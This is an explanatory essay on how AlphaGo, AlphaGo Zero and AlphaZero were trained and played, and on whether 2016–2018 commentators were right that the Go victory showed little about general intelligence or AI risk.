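# What AlphaGo did and did not show about general intelligence: the sceptical commentary of 2016–2018

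## How AlphaGo worked and what it won

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company that Google acquired in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Over the next three years a number of researchers and journalists argued publicly that the win showed little or nothing about general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones (the exact definition is in dispute). They mostly pointed to how the program worked. It could play only Go, could not explain its moves, and relied on exact knowledge of the rules. Judging those reasons requires some understanding of the program's design. It also helps to distinguish the trained system from the training method, since people call both "AlphaGo". The trained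 system is the finished program with its learned numbers fixed, and the training method is the procedure that produced those numbers and that engineers can run again.

### The game and its size

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures an opposing stone or group by completely surrounding it. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other, and the game ends when both pass or one resigns. The game involves no chance and both players can see the whole board, so in principle a computer could find perfect play by following every possible sequence of moves to its end and reasoning backwards.

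In practice, no computer can search every possible sequence of moves in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives 250^150, or roughly 10^360, possible sequences. The figure of 10^170 often quoted for Go counts board positions, not sequences. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. At that rate, 10^360 sequences would take more than 10^351 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

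Chess is also too big to search to the end, at about 10^123 sequences. Chess programs instead looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting position with a formula that programmers had written by hand. Nobody could write such a formula for Go, because the stones are all alike and the value of an early move may not become clear until a hundred moves later. Many researchers had concluded that a good scoring function for Go was impossible to represent or learn, according to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014). The best programs of the time scored a position by counting the wins over many "rollouts", in which the program played the game to the end with quick, partly random moves. This method got them to the level of a strong amateur.

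### Imitation, self-play and evaluation

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind used two neural networks to reduce the search. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes little by little until the outputs fit the data. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can ignore most of the 250. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the program can stop searching long before the end of the game.

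The team first trained a network to imitate human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. They paired each position with the move the human had chosen and adjusted the network's weights, batch by batch, to make that move more probable. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other research group. AlphaGo itself used a smaller, faster version that scored 55.4%. The team also trained a cruder policy for rollouts, which matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds to choose a move, compared with three milliseconds for the full network.

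The second stage was self-play, in which a copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted +1 and a loss −1, and after each batch of games, training made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. This method is imprecise, because winners also make bad moves, but over some 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128, about a day of computing) good moves became more probable overall. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

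Without looking ahead, AlphaGo's self-play network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Its imitation network won 55% against Pachi running 400,000 simulations a move, four times as many as in the 85% test, so self-play lifted the win rate from somewhere above 55% to 85%. Accounts of AlphaGo often compare the 85% with 11% for imitation alone, but the 11% belongs to an older network trained by Maddison and colleagues, which Silver and colleagues cite only as the previous best. The otherwise reliable *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) mistakenly attributes it to AlphaGo's own imitation network. The gain from self-play was large, but much smaller than a jump from 11% would suggest, and good imitation accounts for much of AlphaGo's strength.

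The third stage produced the value network. The team first trained it to predict the winner from positions in human games, but it memorised the games, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the 29 million positions from 160,000 games amounted to far fewer independent examples. The team then had the self-play network generate over 30 million new games and kept one position from each. With this data, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out repeatedly with the self-play network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

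### One move through the search

Neither network played the matches alone. Before each move AlphaGo ran a tree search, which means looking ahead by trying out sequences of moves and comparing where they lead. The variety it used, Monte Carlo tree search, had been standard in Go programs for years, and the new part was to let the networks steer it. The search consists of many short trips down the tree of possible moves. At every branching point on a trip, the program picks the move with the highest score:

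score = Q + c × P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result so far of simulations that passed through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that favours moves the policy network rates highly and shrinks as the program visits them more often.

In this example with invented numbers, AlphaGo is comparing three moves after nine trips. Q ranges from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and c is 1.

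| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The tenth trip goes through B. The program applies the same rule from the opponent's side to choose a reply, and so on until it reaches the edge of what it has explored. There it makes two estimates. The value network gives 0.70, and a fast rollout to the end of the game ends in a win, which counts as 1. AlphaGo weighted the two equally, so the position gets 0.85. B's average, now over three trips, rises from 0.55 to 0.65, so the eleventh trip goes through B again. This time the value network gives 0.60 but the rollout ends in a loss, so the position gets 0.30. B's average drops to 0.56 and its score to 0.76. A's score has risen slightly to 0.78, so the twelfth trip goes through A.

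After thousands of such trips, the program plays the move it has visited most. If that move is B, the search has outweighed the policy network, which rated A twice as probable.

The probabilities P came from the imitation network, although the self-play network was the better player. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better that way, presumably because human players spread their choices over several promising moves and the self-play network concentrated on one. Self-play still contributed to the search through the value network.

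They also measured how much each part contributed by playing versions of AlphaGo with parts removed against one another. They rated these versions on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap means the stronger side wins about 79% of games.

| Version (single machine) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
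| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| All parts together | 2,890 |

Crazy Stone, the best rival program in the tournament, rated 1,929. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. Researchers had thought a value network impossible, yet it was the part AlphaGo could most easily do without, as long as it kept the old-fashioned rollouts. The full program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

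### The matches of 2015 to 2017

That larger version played Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, in private in London in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before, and the usual forecast was that this was at least ten years away. In *AlphaGo*, the blog post announcing the result, DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016) stressed that the program had learned to win through general-purpose methods and was not an "expert system" of hand-written rules.

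Go players were less impressed, with reason, since Fan ranked around 633rd in the world, according to the ranking cited in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Lee Sedol studied the published games and predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. But the program he played, five months after the Fan match, had changed. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists the differences: larger networks, longer training, and a value network trained on games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search, rather than by the policy network alone. The team repeated that last step several times, so each round of training used games from a stronger player than the one before. The new version ran on 48 TPUs, Google's custom chips.

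AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Its 37th move in the second game became the best-known moment of the match. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and Lee spent more than twelve minutes on his answer. Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this number came from the imitation network. The same network supplied the search with its probabilities, so the move began with a bonus thousands of times smaller than that of an ordinary candidate. The positions that followed must have kept scoring well for the search to choose it. Lee lost the game and said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but the move had convinced him it was creative. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalled that about a hundred moves later the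 stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

A move of the same kind decided the fourth game, which Lee won. His 78th move wedged a white stone between two black ones. Google also put this move's chance of being played at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo played badly after it. The developers spent the next day looking for a bug and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the team, told IT Brew (*Where does AlphaGo go now*, 2025) that the only bug was Lee's ingenuity.

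No other human won an official game against AlphaGo, which played 74 by Wikipedia's count. In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. In May, AlphaGo played a three-game match at Wuzhen against Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world. According to the Taiwanese news report *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026), Ke had once put his own chances against AlphaGo at 60 or 70 per cent. He lost all three games and wept towards the end of the last.

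### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without human games. It has one neural network instead of the two in earlier versions. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights were random at the start of training, so its first games were close to random play.

The training method put the tree search inside the learning loop. For each position in a game against itself, the program ran a search of 1,600 trips, which took about 0.4 seconds and produced a new set of move probabilities, π, from the number of visits to each move. Because a search looks ahead, π usually points to better moves than the network's first guess p. When the game was over, the program also knew the winner, z. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

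(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme weights. The first term shrinks as the network's forecast approaches the real result, and the second as its first guess approaches the outcome of the search. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network a better target. Rollouts dropped out altogether.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, the team played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match. Zero won 100–0, using four TPUs to the older version's 48. During training it had rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them for variations nobody had seen. It was late to learn "ladders", long capturing chases that human beginners learn in their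 first lessons.

Zero's 100–0 score reflects both the discarding of human games and better engineering. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but within a day Zero was beating it. In their tests, a more modern network design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master, which had the new design but began from human games, rated 4,858, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. A larger Zero that trained for 40 days reached 5,185 and beat Master 89–11. Most of the improvement since Seoul was therefore already present in a program that had learned from human games, and Zero showed that those games were unnecessary.

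The programmers still gave Zero the exact rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games, and they built the shape of the board into its network. Its successor AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero then applied it to video games without being given the rules. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, estimated that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now needs a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

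### The argument about general AI

AlphaGo arrived during a public argument about the dangers of much more capable machines. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, which considered what could happen if machines surpassed people at nearly every kind of thinking, and why people might then be unable to control them. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced similar fears that year. Others thought it was far too early to worry, including the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. While the AlphaGo match was still on, the neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested in Scientific American that improvement through self-play might be the core of any intelligent system, including a general one. But even people who were very alarmed about AI did not have to believe that AlphaGo was a general system. Eliezer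 Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and an early advocate of research on AI risk, wrote in the institute's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in October 2017 that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI". In two years, though, computer Go had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far out of human reach, and he counted that speed as evidence that abilities in other fields could also rise abruptly.

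## What commentators said and the argument their remarks add up to

The sceptics shared Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and so did the people who built it. In a post after the Seoul match, Google's AlphaGo team wrote that "we're still a long way" from a machine that could learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, was more dismissive, calling the win "not true artificial intelligence", according to Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2016 essay by Loukides and Lorica from the technology publisher O'Reilly, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that researchers would have to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) "before we can even think of getting to true AI".

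Hardly anyone took AlphaGo for a general AI, then. The disagreement was about what else its win could show.

### One game and nothing else

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, repeatedly argued that superhuman success at one narrow task does not bring even ordinary human performance across the many tasks people do. On 30 March 2016, in *Deep Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a discussion on the US radio programme The Diane Rehm Show, he called AlphaGo a tremendous technical achievement and credited DeepMind's scientists and engineers, but said "All it does is play Go." That autumn, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described existing AI programs as "narrow savants that can do one little thing super well" and contrasted them with people, who can play Go, cross the street and make a decent omelette. By January 2017 he was joking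 that his six-year-old was "a lot smarter than AlphaGo" because the boy could cross the street, "more or less", as Webb (2017) reported in *What AI needs is a dose of realism*.

Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, described an even narrower limit on the same radio programme. She said AlphaGo had won on a 19 by 19 board, but on 29 by 29 or larger "we can't do it yet". This was a fair description of the trained system, since DeepMind had built its networks for the standard board. It left open whether the same training would work on a larger one, and Rus herself said only that the outcome was "questionable" and that the human might win.

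Loukides and Lorica distinguished the AlphaGo program from the approach used to build it. They wrote that "AlphaGo can't play chess or Jeopardy, even on a basic level", and that nobody could use the same software to master chess. They asked whether the same general approach could do it and answered "Probably." AlphaZero later proved them right. They still thought general intelligence was a different kind of achievement, because "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence". In their example, engineers could add to a self-driving car one program that recommends restaurants and another that plays chess with the passenger, but the car would still lack the flexibility to take on a task nobody had prepared it for. They thought general intelligence depended on how abilities work together, which adding more abilities would not supply.

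Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument in *AlphaGo, in context*, a blog post of May 2017 about the match against Ke Jie. He described AlphaGo as a narrow system that could only play Go, and pointed out that neither DeepMind's Atari-playing programs nor Google's search engine used it. He thought, however, that its neural-network components and the people who knew how to work with them were useful for other problems.

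### The human work inside the machine

Some critics objected more to the idea that a machine had won by itself than to the program's range. On 9 March 2016, after the first game of the Seoul match, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for the motion *Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* at an Intelligence Squared U.S. debate in New York. He objected to the storytelling around the research, not to the research itself, and had sold a machine-vision company to Google. He said that translation software works by "scraping the efforts of millions of translators", and that calling the result a free-standing intelligence means pretending that those people do not exist. He applied this to the Seoul match in one sentence: "Their Go games are informing a Go algorithm."

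Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, a report on the debate, described Lee Sedol as playing against the aggregate of 30 million moves by human players. It also reported Lanier's objection to "premature mystery reduction", his term for pretending "we have something working that we really don't". He also worried that if the public forgets who supplies the examples, those people may lose their livelihoods to software that depends on their work.

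Etzioni made a related point on 23 May 2016 at an MIT Technology Review conference in San Francisco. He said that people had built AlphaGo's neural networks and decided what data to feed them, and that "machine learning is still 99% human work." Vanian (2016) reported the remark for Fortune in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*.

Lanier's description fits the policy network of the program that played Lee but not its value network, and it does not fit AlphaGo Zero at all. Etzioni's remark holds up better, because people also designed Zero's network, wrote its training procedure and gave it the rules. But the 99% was a figure of speech, and how much human work goes into a program is weak evidence of what the finished program can do. People designed every part of Deep Blue, for example, and it beat Kasparov. The human share matters more to the question of whether AI systems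 could soon improve themselves without engineers.

### Why a board game might be a special case

Etzioni told Diane Rehm's listeners that Go is "just a game" in which the stones are black or white, the moves are discrete, and anyone can tell who won. He thought language was a far better test. In the autumn interview he described a $50,000 prize his institute had offered for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60%, even though the questions were multiple choice. He added that AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, but a student preparing for an exam cannot look through 30 million old exams marked "successful" or "not successful". He said no program could pick up a book, read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old does.

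Language models now do that routinely. Etzioni was right that language was harder than Go for the programs of 2016. But the gap he described closed within a decade, so the difficulty of language in 2016 was a poor guide to how long it would stay difficult.

On the radio programme, Shivon Zilis, an investor at Bloomberg Beta, argued that games have more in common with the rest of life than they seem to. In her example, a doctor looks for clues in the patient's symptoms and "wins" by naming the right disease, so systems that win complex games might be useful in medicine. Etzioni agreed about narrow tasks with a great deal of data, such as finding tumours in scans. He did not think such systems would work for the ordinary conversation in which a doctor and a patient try to find out what is causing a sore back.

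The most authoritative statement of this point came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. VentureBeat interviewed him at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2018 for *AGI is nowhere close to being a reality* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He said board games are "quite easy in some ways" because their transition model, the rule that determines what situation follows each action, is exact and a program can learn it easily. A program that plans by looking ahead needs such a rule to work out where its possible moves would lead. In Go, the rule is to place the stone and remove whatever it captures, which takes a few lines of code. Nobody can write out the rule for a robot in a kitchen, and Hassabis called the real world "much more tricky".

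Hassabis also said that existing systems learned slowly and could not efficiently transfer what they had learned from one domain to another. A person picks up an Atari game much faster than a program does, because the person can soon tell which shapes on the screen to run from and which to go towards. AlphaZero, for example, trained on some 2.9 billion board positions, based on the article's figures of about 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each.

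Others made the same point about what the method requires. Karpathy had listed seven properties that made Go convenient for AlphaGo, and several researchers told Quanta Magazine much the same in 2018.

None of this committed Hassabis to thinking that general AI was far away. The phrase "nowhere close" came from the headline, while Hassabis himself said "There's still much further to go." In a later interview with CMSWire he again described games as "a lot easier than the messy real world". Yet OODA Loop's *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* reports that he forecast general AI within five to ten years. The two views are compatible, because how easy Go is and how soon other problems will be solved are separate questions.

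### What the commentators said about danger

On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game in Seoul, Scientific American published *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an essay by Michael Littman, a professor of computer science at Brown University. Despite its reassuring title, the essay hardly discusses danger. Littman (2016) argues that "machines will likely replace us in any well-defined task", because a device built for one purpose has no unnecessary equipment. A handaxe digs up roots better than a hand, and a hoe does so better than a handaxe, though the hoe is worse at cutting wood. An unaided swimmer has reached a depth of 331 feet, and one with fins, weights and inflatable bags has reached 702 feet, while people in machines have reached the bottom of the sea. The best chess program would beat the best human player about 76% of the time.

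On this account, AlphaGo won *because* it was narrow. Littman then asks how people can remain valuable if specialised machines eventually outdo them at everything, and answers that human intelligence keeps redefining itself, so the measures of success change too. The body of the article addresses this worry about human worth, but not the fear that people might lose control of a much more capable machine.

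Etzioni did address that fear. On the radio he separated it from the question of jobs, which he thought people should already be discussing, and called talk of superintelligence "irresponsible". He also said the public could use a "canary in the coal mine", an achievement that would warn that general AI was coming, and that neither chess nor Go was one. In June he published an essay in Wired titled "Deep learning isn't a dangerous magic genie. It's just math". UW CSE's *Oren Etzioni in Wired*, a page from his old department at the University of Washington, reproduces passages from the essay. In them he lists beating the top humans at Go among the achievements of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He nonetheless wrote that deep learning was "far from magic" and that machine learning was no genie "ready to spring from a bottle and run amok". He described it as one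 step in a research effort that would take decades or perhaps centuries.

When Scientific American asked Etzioni that autumn about the warnings from Hawking and Musk, he said that AI could "absolutely" spell doom for the human race over a thousand years. But he put existential risks "decades away if not centuries away", and he did not want them to distract people from jobs, weapons and discrimination. In January 2017 he complained that Bostrom and Musk, like the optimist Ray Kurzweil, had no data behind their "wild extrapolations". Etzioni had some data of his own from a survey of leading AI researchers, which bears on how far off general AI is but not on how dangerous it would be.

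Rus was not worried either, but for a reason unrelated to AlphaGo: "There's always the red button" to turn the machine off. Karpathy ended his 2017 post by saying he wrote it to temper a public belief that general AI was near. His claim was about timing, so someone could accept it and still think that general AI would be dangerous whenever it came.

Other researchers drew different lessons from the same match. In *Rise of the Machines*, a report for the news agency AFP, Le Roux (2016) collected three of their views on 12 March, the day AlphaGo took a 3–0 lead. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that such fast progress "makes the question of the long-term outcome more urgent", and called for a new discipline devoted to keeping powerful systems under human control. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fears and hoped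 for benefits in health and space exploration. Anders Sandberg of Oxford said that the win was not the beginning of the end of humanity, at least if people aimed for safe AI and not merely capable AI. He compared symbolic events to the peaks of waves and advised watching the flood beneath them. Russell and Sandberg were talking about how fast the methods were improving, so their points did not depend on AlphaGo being general.

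### The dismissal as an argument

Put together, the sceptical remarks suggest an argument with three premises and two conclusions:

1. AlphaGo does one thing, which is play Go.
2. It cannot say why it moves as it does.
3. Its method needs conditions that the world rarely offers, such as exact rules and a clear winner.
4. Therefore the win shows nothing about general intelligence.
5. Therefore there is no reason to worry about general AI.

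No one quoted here put forward all five lines, which are a reconstruction and make a stronger argument than most of the commentators did. Etzioni came closest, with his denial that Go was a warning sign and his remarks about superintelligence. Hassabis and the AlphaGo team accepted only premises about the program's limits. Their remarks support the claim that the win showed *little* about general intelligence, but not that it showed nothing.

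Commentators also used the premise that the program cannot explain itself to argue for concern rather than reassurance. *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable*, published in The Conversation, raises the concern that "we have no insight into the methods" such a program will find. A machine that cannot explain itself may be less intelligent than a person in that respect, and also harder to supervise.

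The step to the first conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that AlphaGo's win could be informative only through what AlphaGo itself could do. Loukides and Lorica did not assume this. They thought that the program could not play chess but that its approach probably could, so they took the win as evidence about problems beyond Go. Russell did not assume it either, since he took the win as evidence about the speed of research. Someone who dismisses the win can reply that the method depends on exact rules, so the win is evidence about the speed of research only on games and similar problems. This is the best reason to think the win showed little, and its strength depends on how far engineers could relax the method's requirements.

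The second conclusion needs even more support. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before AlphaGo played a professional, so his case for concern could not have rested on Go, and showing that Go is weak evidence does not remove it. To get from "this win is no reason to worry" to "there is no reason to worry", a sceptic has to make further claims. Etzioni added that general AI was decades or centuries off and that nearer problems deserved the attention. Rus added that people could always switch the machine off. The conclusion depends mostly on these claims, and none of them follows from the fact that AlphaGo could play only Go.

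### Four subjects for one remark

Much of the confusion arises because "AlphaGo" and "AI" could each mean several things. A remark might be about the trained system, or about the training method and what else engineers could achieve with it. It might be about the pace of the field, meaning how quickly new abilities were arriving and how near general AI was. Or it might be about general AI risk, the claim that AI with broad abilities could cause catastrophic harm that people are unable to stop or correct. "It can't play chess" is true of the AlphaGo of 2016 but false of the training method, and without further argument it has no bearing on the pace of the field or general AI risk.

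| Remark | Main subject | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Littman, March 2016: replacement "in any well-defined task" | Specialised machines and human worth | Whether he meant to say anything about general AI risk |
| Lanier, March 2016: "Their Go games are informing a Go algorithm" | Training method | Whether he also meant to play down the pace of the field |
| Etzioni, May 2016: "99% human work" | Training method | Whether the human share would fall, and how fast |
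| Etzioni, June 2016: no genie about to "run amok" | General AI risk and pace | How much the limits of Go programs contribute to the case |
| Loukides and Lorica, 2016: cannot play chess; the approach "probably" could | Trained system, then training method | How far beyond games the approach would reach |
| Karpathy, May 2017: plays Go and nothing else | Trained system; pace in the closing note | Whether a distant general AI would be dangerous |
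| Hassabis, December 2018: "quite easy in some ways" | Training method | How long the harder problems would take |

Littman's essay is the hardest to classify. The headline concerns an apocalypse, the line beneath it describes the win as "a relatively narrow achievement", and the body is about tools. Editors often write headlines, and the published page does not show who wrote this one. A reader who saw only the top of the page would have taken away the premise about narrowness and the conclusion about danger, connected by an argument that Littman never made.

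In September 2023 Lanier argued that humanity had nothing to fear from AI, according to Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023). His sentence about Go fits the view of responsibility he expressed in 2016 at least as well as it fits that later reassurance. In 2016 he was speaking for a motion against trusting AI's promise, and he warned that engineering without a clear grounding in reality "does become dangerous". His example was a drone that kills the wrong people. He said it made no difference whether an intelligent algorithm had chosen badly or the machine had simply malfunctioned, and that what mattered was whether people could use such machines responsibly.

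## "It can only play Go": a narrow program and a general training method

Oren Etzioni said that all AlphaGo does is play Go. This was true of the program that beat Lee Sedol, but it leaves open whether DeepMind's training method was equally limited. Skill is how well a system performs at one task. The breadth of a trained system is the range of tasks it performs well with its weights fixed. The breadth of a training method is the range of tasks on which engineers can rerun it to produce a skilled system. A music school that trains excellent violinists and excellent drummers has a broad method, even if none of its violinists can drum.

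As a trained system, the first AlphaGo had almost no breadth. Its networks accepted only a Go board, so they could not take a chess position as input. It was narrow within Go, too. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, pointed out that AlphaGo and its successors could not do several things that human players can do without further training: tell whether a position is symmetrical, see whether Black has more stones than White, choose a move that loses territory on purpose, or play on a board of another size.

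### Putting a number on breadth

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They looked for what experts' informal definitions of human intelligence had in common, and summarised intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards. They used rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine will understand instructions, just as a tester cannot explain a maze to a rat.

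The formal version adds up the agent's scores over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected score in an environment, between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. In a toy case with three environments, whose shortest programs take 1, 2 and 3 bits, the second has half the weight of the first and the third has half the weight of the second.

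| Environment | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The specialist is perfect at C and useless elsewhere, and the half-competent generalist easily outscores it. AlphaGo is a much more extreme specialist. If the shortest program for Go took 500 bits, perfect play would add about 3 × 10^−151 to AlphaGo's score. The program that beat Lee therefore had almost no general intelligence by the measure of one of DeepMind's founders.

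The ranking depends heavily on the weights, however. A specialist that was perfect at A alone would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. With equal weights of one third, it would score 0.33 and lose to the generalist's 0.50. Legg and Hutter justified their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the emphasis on many environments. Driving a car would also get a minuscule weight, like most other things people want machines to do. The measure is also hard to turn into a test, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit.

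In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring performance alone. He argued that engineers can "buy" any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the skill reveals little about the system. He thought people find this hard to accept because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also work for other tasks. A chess program may have reached the same skill by a method that works for nothing else. In his view, the program's skill then mostly reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

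His measure therefore divides what a system achieves by what it started with and what it went through. Leaving out some terms, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty term in Chollet's measure raises a system's score for coping with situations unlike those it learned from. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in training, so the person is roughly ninety times more efficient on the experience term alone. AlphaGo Zero's skill earns it only a little credit under the measure.

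Chollet and his colleagues have sometimes overstated this point. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run tests of this kind, attributes superhuman Go to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts" in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But Go has far too many positions to memorise, and AlphaGo's value network was almost as accurate on new positions as on those in its training data. AlphaGo generalised very well from one Go position to another, though not from Go to anything else.

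The two measures agree about the AlphaGo of 2016, but they can disagree about other systems. A machine with mediocre skill at a thousand tasks, all learned from enormous amounts of data, might score well on Legg and Hutter's sum and badly on Chollet's ratio. Both measures can also apply to a training method, if learning counts as part of what the agent does. Judged this way, AlphaGo's method scores better than AlphaGo did, though an engineer has to give it the rules of each game, which Legg and Hutter's agents have to discover for themselves.

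### The same method on chess and shogi

In December 2017, DeepMind tested whether its method worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a version of the AlphaGo Zero method made less specific to Go and applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

Chess was a reasonable test because the network's design suited Go better than chess. The network relied on convolution, which detects the same small patterns everywhere on the board. This fits the rules of Go closely, since whether a stone survives depends on its neighbours and a group works much the same way anywhere. It fits chess less well, because pawns move only forwards, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Shogi also lets players put captured pieces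 back on the board as their own.

The team used the same network design, search, training procedure and settings for all three games. The only setting that varied was the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the number of legal moves. They also removed some features that only made sense for Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples, but AlphaZero did not. AlphaZero also predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. For each game, the team supplied the rules and a way of encoding the board and the moves, and the network's weights started out random.

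| Game | Training time needed to overtake | Result of 100 games (won–drawn–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion: 4 hours | 28–72–0 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion: under 2 hours | 90–2–8 against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo version that beat Lee: 8 hours | 60–0–40 against AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |

Training took only hours because DeepMind used 5,000 of its TPU chips to generate the games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one. Critics also complained that Stockfish had too little memory in the chess match and an artificial limit of one minute a move. For the final version of the paper, which Science published in December 2018, the two programs played 1,000 games under conditions closer to a real tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

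AlphaZero also played differently from its rivals. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and made up for the difference by choosing more carefully which to examine. Stockfish's programmers had spent years refining its formula for scoring positions, drawing on strong players' knowledge, while AlphaZero's network had learned to score positions from self-play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method for playing games could be "general *and* strong".

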